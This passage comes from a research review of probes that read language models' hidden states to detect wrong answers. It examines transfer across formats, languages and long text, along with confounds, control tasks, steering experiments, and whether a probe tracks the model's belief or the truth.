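Ha and Vo mainly aimed to improve transfer by giving the probe extra inputs, which they call data-agnostic features, whose meaning should not depend on the dataset. For multiple-choice questions, these are the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy of those probabilities. For short answers, they are the average and maximum, over the answer's tokens, of both each token's negative log probability and the next-token entropy. The probe is a random forest that receives these four or five numbers along with the 4,096 entries of the last answer token's hidden state at a middle layer.

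The extra features improved performance on new datasets in most cases but reduced it in others. To give these features more influence, Ha and Vo kept only the 300 hidden-state entries that correlated most strongly with the labels, but this didn't consistently increase the benefit. In the cases that failed, the forest put too little weight on the extra features compared with the hidden-state entries. Training doesn't correct this, because it optimizes only for performance on the training dataset, where task-specific entries are useful.

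Leaving out the raw signals may work better than adding to them. When Srey and colleagues combined attention weights with the average highest token probability, the AUROC in new formats rose only from 0.530 to 0.567. Internal variance, which includes neither attention weights nor raw hidden states, reached 0.746. Ha and Vo use five features for multiple-choice questions and four different ones for short answers, so a probe that uses these features can't transfer from one format to the other.

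### Other languages

Changing the language can hurt a probe's performance less than changing the format. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained linear probes on a model's answers to French questions and tested them on five other languages without further training. They used questions from MKQA, which contains translated Google searches, and from Global-MMLU, a set of translated exam questions from which they removed the answer options. GPT-4.1 models judged the answers, and their labels matched those of native speakers in 90.3% of a sample.

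The probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers and learns the weights during training. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3 8B at the last token of the answer and includes probes trained on the test language for comparison. The probe trained and tested on French scored 0.82 on MKQA and 0.78 on Global-MMLU.

| Test language | MKQA, trained on French | MKQA, trained on test language | Global-MMLU, trained on French | Global-MMLU, trained on test language |
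|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the ranking gets worse as languages become less similar to French. Spanish and Japanese fit this pattern on MKQA, but Russian did better than Polish and English, and the Global-MMLU scores hardly differ. The Japanese result on MKQA is the most informative because a probe trained on Japanese did better than any other, so the hidden states contain a strong signal that the French-trained probe misses.

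At the last token of the question, the AUROCs were generally lower than at the end of the answer, but the probabilities were usually better calibrated. On Russian Global-MMLU questions, the French-trained probe's calibration error was 0.21 at the end of the question and 0.42 at the end of the answer. On French questions, it was 0.16 at both positions. The researchers suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between languages. But Qwen3 answered 27% of these questions correctly in French and 22% in Russian, a difference too small to explain an error of 0.42 by itself.

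The average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, ranked answers about as well as the probe, with AUROCs on MKQA of 0.81 for Spanish, 0.79 for Russian and 0.81 for Japanese. The probe's main advantage was calibration, but a user with some labelled answers could recalibrate the token probabilities instead.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* tests whether probes trained on ordinary Hindi or English can detect wrong answers to questions in Hinglish, the mixture of the two languages that many people in South Asia type to chatbots. The benchmark uses 2,242 Hindi questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. A program replaced some content words with English translations (the target was 40%) and left the Hindi grammar intact. The table shows the results at the last token of the prompt and of the answer.

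| Model | Hindi-trained, prompt | Hindi-trained, answer | English-trained, prompt | English-trained, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.876 | 0.934 |

The end of the answer was always the better position, and Hindi-trained probes always beat English-trained ones. In 11 of the 12 cases, the AUROC was within 0.05 of a Hinglish-trained probe's.

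But this isn't a clean test of transfer, because each mixed question is a rewritten Hindi question from the training set. The Hindi-trained probe had already been trained on labels for nearly the same questions, which may partly explain why it beat the Hinglish-trained probe in four of six cases.

The labels are another problem. Mistral correctly answered only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions and less than 1% of the mixed ones, so its AUROC of 0.991 depends on at most 22 correct answers. It answered 61% of the English questions correctly. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference, so a correct English answer would be marked wrong if the reference was in Hindi. If the models often did this, a probe could score well just by recognising the answer's language.

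### From short answers to long text

Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers. Kyriakou and colleagues limited answers to 40 tokens, the Hinglish study used prompts requesting short, direct answers, and Cohen and colleagues ran their probes before the answer began. The exception is the second half of *From Signals to Transfer*, where Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on their seven benchmarks to claims from long text.

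Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, books, cities and other subjects. One language model extracted the claims, and another judged whether they were true. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table shows average AUROCs on the other eight sets of text.

| Method | Training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
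|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | Seven benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Last token's hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance | Seven benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The last-token probe trained on short answers was only slightly better than guessing on long ones. Internal variance did better on all three models, although by only 0.004 on Gemma. It never beat token entropy, which is one of its three inputs and needs no training. Someone without labelled long answers therefore has little reason to prefer a pretrained probe to token entropy.

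The biography results also show how a change of labels can look like a failure to transfer. For Qwen3-8B, the last-token probe trained on biography claims had an AUROC of 0.782 on the set of biographies that supplied its training data, but only 0.647 on a second set. The two sets had the same topic and almost identical prompts, but the judging model had reference texts only for the first. It accepted 33% of the claims in the first set and 67% in the second, so some of the drop in AUROC may come from the labels.

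Changing the generating model mattered less. Srey and colleagues used internal-variance probes on three models to score claims written by Qwen3-8B. The probe reached 0.687 on Qwen3-4B, 0.681 on Qwen3-8B itself and 0.643 on Gemma. Han and colleagues also found that a small model can score claims written by a much larger one.

These tests score extracted claims, so they don't show how well a probe on full stops in running text would transfer. A probe trained on short answers hasn't learned which information about earlier sentences to ignore when it is applied to a full stop in the middle of a biography. Changing the language adds another difficulty, because Japanese and Hindi sentences often end with a different character from the Latin full stop, and so with a different token. A direct test would be to train a probe at the sentence ends of French biographies, run it on Japanese biographies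 of other people, and compare it with a probe trained on Japanese.

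## Does the probe read the model's uncertainty or something that goes with it?

A probe that separates right statements from wrong ones may rely on any difference between the two. For instance, models make more errors on hard questions and about obscure people, so a probe that detects difficulty or obscurity can have a high AUROC even if the hidden state contains no assessment of the statement. The table lists the main rival explanations for the performance of a probe at the ends of sentences, with a control for each.

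| What the probe may detect | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Models get exact dates wrong more often than birthplaces | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Topic or rarity of the entity | A model knows less about minor chemists than about Curie | Compare true and false sentences about the same person |
| Length and position | Long sentences have more chances to be wrong | Compare the probe with a classifier that gets only length and position |
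| Wording | Sentences with numbers are wrong more often | Compare the probe with a classifier that gets only the text |
| Labelling artefacts | The checker marks true but obscure claims as false | Check a sample by hand and test the probe on those labels |

Difficulty alone can produce a respectable score. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with 10% wrong answers, and half are hard, with 50% wrong answers. A probe that detects only hard questions gives the same score to every answer to a question. Hard questions account for 5/6 of the wrong answers and 5/14 of the right ones. Counting ties as half,

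AUROC = (5/6)(9/14) + ½[(5/6)(5/14) + (1/6)(9/14)] ≈ 0.74

Given two answers to the same question, this probe does no better than chance at picking the right one. Someone could still use it to decide which answers to check, but not to determine whether Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910 or 1911.

A more general control is a surface baseline that combines all the visible features. The difference in AUROC between this baseline and a classifier that also gets the hidden states measures how much the hidden states add. A classifier that reads the whole text is a stricter test than *ROM*'s controls for position and individual words.

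### Control tasks with random labels

A probe with many parameters may also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe has to memorise which word has which label. The measure is

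selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another scores 96% and 70%, the second provides better evidence that the hidden states encode grammar, because memorising explains less of its success. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to have high selectivity, meaning a large gap between the two scores, while non-linear probes tend to have low selectivity.

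A similar control for sentence ends could give every sentence about a person the same label, chosen at random for each person. If a probe predicts these labels for new sentences about the same people, it can recognise the people, and may do well on the real task by memorising which people the model makes mistakes about. When the training and test sets contain different people, the probe should score no better than chance on the control. A higher score would suggest that information has leaked between the sets.

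Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random labels in control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

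For error detection, the bigger problem is that a probe can pass this test under most of the rival explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. But a probe that detects only difficulty would also have high selectivity, because difficulty predicts errors and not random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, requires a control with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that surface differences allow. Error detection needs both, because high selectivity alone doesn't rule out these explanations.

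### Predicting errors before the answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied many of these controls to a single probe. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. In each logic puzzle, it had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's working, so this did not test sentence ends. Kirin excluded responses in which the model had already stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens. The table compares predictors of whether the eventual answer would be correct.

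| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Average and lowest token log probability | 0.515 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.641 |
| Number of proof steps and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the text | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on the text | 0.770 |

The hidden-state probe scored 0.243 higher than token probabilities and 0.118 higher than word frequencies, but DeBERTa, a language model given only the visible text, did about as well as the probe. But DeBERTa's result depended heavily on how the responses were labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer in it instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

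A tie means that someone can get the prediction without access to the hidden states, but even a robust tie wouldn't prove that the probe relies on superficial wording. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so another model with enough knowledge could, in principle, work out the same things from it.

Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. A baseline using token probabilities and six facts about each puzzle scored 0.681, hidden states scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. The baseline had some advantage because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle.

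Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain all of the probe's accuracy. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Token probabilities and puzzle features did so 52% of the time. But word frequencies did as well as the probe, at 75%, and timing may account for both results. The wrong answer came sooner in 78% of all 237 such pairs in the data. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came sooner, and 52% when it didn't. The probe may therefore detect that the model is about to answer early, which often goes with an error in these puzzles. On school mathematics and on a closely related model, the same-question results were not clearly better than guessing.

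Earlier versions of the experiment had more basic problems. They used the text up to the line that gives the final answer, but in one set of puzzles, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. On the mathematics problems, only 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of those with a readable answer were correct. Many of the answers counted as wrong had been cut off by the 224-token limit, so a probe could do well by predicting which answers would be long.

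The classifier meant to combine hidden states with surface features also failed to do so. It compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features, which left the surface features with almost no weight. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the surface features afterwards.

### What hidden states add to the output

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a broader surface baseline from five kinds of information: the answer, its format, its text, the prompt, and a group that includes token scores and agreement between samples. They trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a hidden-state probe's score as a sixth input and measured the change in AUROC.

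The model did two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, it had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its name and description. In the second, it answered multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
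| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically reliable, but the hidden states added least in the recall task, where they did best on their own. In that task, an answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number missing from the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong weakness counted as correct. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could memorise which ones existed. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers reached 0.983. The hidden-state probe's 0.944 may therefore come largely from recognising particular numbers.

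The gains in recall were also small because the baseline left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the gain of 0.0016 in recall was 14% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC, and the gain of 0.0289 in multiple choice was 16% of the corresponding distance. By this measure, hidden states helped about equally in both tasks.

The gain from hidden states depends on how complete the baseline is, so a large gain can simply mean that the baseline was weak. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the original baseline included only the text of the option it chose. Adding the full response reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing token scores and sample agreement increased the gain but lowered the combined AUROC.

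Li and colleagues also tried re-encoding. They turned each number from Qwen's recall answers into a statement that the number existed in the catalogue, then trained a probe on the hidden states for these statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

### When a probe predicts a different property

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, trained probes to predict whether irrelevant details would affect a model's confidence. One of their physics problems gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 J for all four floor areas tested. But when the area increased from 10 to 80 m², the log probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats, so its probability fell by almost two-thirds.

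The benchmark has 155 families of four problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. A family is sensitive if the log probability of the right answer drops by at least 0.5 nats between the first version and at least one other. Sensitivity differs from correctness because a model can answer all four versions in a sensitive family correctly.

At the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. A probe trained to predict correctness predicted sensitivity about as well, at 0.766. Hard problems tend to produce both errors and unstable confidence, so either probe can partly predict the other's target. After the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness could explain, the remainder still predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.738. Because the two targets overlap, a good AUROC for detecting errors doesn't establish that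 a probe measures correctness rather than a related property.

The probe compared less favourably with surface baselines. A classifier that used only next-token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.727, which was not clearly different from the probe's score. Adding hidden states to a combination of nine output measurements raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain of 0.067 ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so the gain may be zero.

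The nine-feature baseline also did worse than entropy alone, which was one of its inputs. Li and colleagues guard against this by checking that their combined baseline is not much worse than any of its parts. The classifier that used every input gained only 0.045 over entropy alone, a difference that is hard to measure with 135 families in the test.

In one transfer test, a comparison with shuffled labels showed that an apparently good result could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues held out a whole area of physics, and the probe's AUROC was 0.750, but the comparison gave a p-value of 0.368.

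### Readable information the model may not use

Even if a hidden state contains information about errors, the model may not use it. Suppose two entries of a hidden state both rise when the text is about an obscure person, but later layers use only the first to choose the next word. A probe that relies on the second entry can be just as accurate as one that relies on the first. Changing the second entry would change the probe's score but not the text. This wouldn't show that the model doesn't use obscurity, because it uses the first entry.

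Researchers often test whether a model uses what a probe reads by steering the model, as Zur and colleagues did. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it at the end of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best, at three strengths in each direction. None of the wrong answers became right, although the probes had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73.

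Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without helping to cause them, or changing one layer at one token may be too weak an intervention. A third possibility is that the direction captures only a general difference between right and wrong answers, which would not supply a missing fact such as the year 1911.

The exact zero is also suspicious. It remained zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, which should have made some wrong answers right by chance. The experiment may therefore have been unable to detect a successful correction.

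In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to its own answer detected errors better than the probe did. The largest gap is 0.157 in the paper's text but 0.101 in its table. The probe, however, could be used before the model had written anything.

Kirin's steering experiments are more informative because they included a check that the intervention changed the output, and that stronger interventions changed it more. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, but none consistently increased the share of correct answers on held-out questions. However, the tests were small and used directions from older probes, not from the probe that predicted errors before the answer.

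Mishra and colleagues found an intervention that did work without using the probe's direction. They disabled four attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in layer 16 of Qwen. On 20 highly sensitive families, this cancelled the drop in confidence and often reversed it, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The same procedure had no reliable effect in the two other models. Adding the probe's direction to stable families made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice the probe's own scale, so the direction captures only part of what affects the model's confidence.

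An intervention can also come too late, since Zur and colleagues could rarely change an answer once the model had committed to it. Researchers could get better evidence that a model does not use a signal by removing the signal from every layer and token where a probe can find it. The negative result would be much more convincing if the text stayed the same after this removal but changed when they removed a signal that the model is known to use.

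### Doubt in words and disagreement in samples

Steering can change how much doubt a model expresses. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* averages the hidden states at the last token of questions that a model answered with a lot of expressed doubt, then subtracts the same average for questions it answered with little. The result is a direction for verbal uncertainty. In all three models tested, adding this direction made the answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

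Verbal uncertainty is a poor substitute for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between them was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and only 0.05 on PopQA. Hallucination detectors that used both measures had a higher AUROC than those that used semantic entropy alone, by 0.005 to 0.22, in all nine pairings of model and dataset.

The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.534 and verbal uncertainty 0.757. The labels probably explain much of this gap. Qwen refused to answer 37% of the questions, and these refusals were labelled as non-hallucinated, making up two-thirds of the answers with that label. Since refusals also express a lot of doubt, a detector could do well by recognising them, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

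The researchers also used the direction to make a model express more doubt when its semantic entropy was high. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all answers, averaged over three datasets. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%, so the model became more cautious but not more accurate.

Random directions also reduced confident errors on Natural Questions, from 40.2% to 35.2%, but the verbal uncertainty direction reduced them more, to 26.2%.

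The hidden state at a full stop may contain information about an earlier "possibly" or "I think", so hedging can affect a sentence-end probe. If hedged sentences in the training data are wrong more often, the probe may learn to detect hedging. Testing the probe on sentences without hedges, such as those in the Curie passage, would show how much it relies on hedging.

### Does the probe follow belief or truth?

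We can define a model's belief as the answer it gives most often in a particular context. When a model is usually right, its beliefs mostly match the facts, so an ordinary test can't show whether a probe follows the beliefs or the facts. Adding a misleading document to the context can separate them, because it can change the model's answer without changing the facts.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to suggest plausible wrong answers. Three models answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one. With the misleading passage, the models often gave wrong answers in nearly all 15 samples. In one example, a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election led Qwen2.5-7B to name him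 as president.

The researchers then selected questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly wrong with the misleading one. On these questions, the models' measured uncertainty fell when they switched to the wrong answer. The measure was

EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

where the aₖ are the K highest raw output scores for the next token. If K is 2 and the scores are 20 and 10, EU is 2/32, or about 0.06. Scores of 40 and 30 give about 0.03. But the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, which is 10 in both cases. Lower uncertainty on this measure therefore doesn't have to mean that the model assigned a higher probability to its answer. The repeated wrong answers are better evidence that the passages changed the models' beliefs.

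Zhou and colleagues' main probe results come from questions without passages. Probes at the last token beat the average log probability of the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was largest on TruthfulQA, where the probes scored 0.71 to 0.79 and the average log probability scored 0.55 to 0.60. The probes evidently use something besides token probabilities, but these results don't show how they would respond to a misleading passage.

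A researcher could extend the experiment to test this. Suppose a model correctly dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1911 when it has no passage, but repeats whatever year the passage gives when it has one. The researcher could train a probe on answers without passages, then supply each of the two possible answers after each of the two possible passages and read the hidden state at the full stop. The table shows the error scores to expect.

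| Year in the passage | Year in the answer | Probe follows truth | Probe follows belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 1911 | Low | Low |
| 1911 | 1910 | High | High |
| 1910 | 1911 | Low | High |
| 1910 | 1910 | High | Low |

Only the last two rows distinguish the two kinds of probe. A probe might also detect a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, and would then give high scores in both of those rows. The researcher supplies the answers, so their wording stays the same when the passage changes.

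Existing results don't settle the question. The scores from Kossen and colleagues' probe fell when they gave the model a passage containing the right answer, but such a passage moves the model's belief towards the truth. Errors that a model repeats in every sample are more informative, and Tan and colleagues' probes detected many of them. Kirin's probe also had an AUROC of 0.69 on answers that agreed with every other readable sample, although only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

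These results suggest that a probe can track more than the model's most common answer. But both compare answers to different questions, so differences in question difficulty could still explain them. Researchers can't control for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question when a model always gives the same answer, unless they supply a different one, as in the proposed test.

A probe can detect whether a sentence is true only to the extent that the model's weights or the text contain information about it. If everything the model learned gave 1910 as the date of Curie's second Nobel Prize, its hidden states would contain nothing to indicate that the correct date is 1911. A probe could still flag a sentence giving 1910 as likely wrong because the model often gets such dates wrong, but it would also flag the sentence if the date were right.
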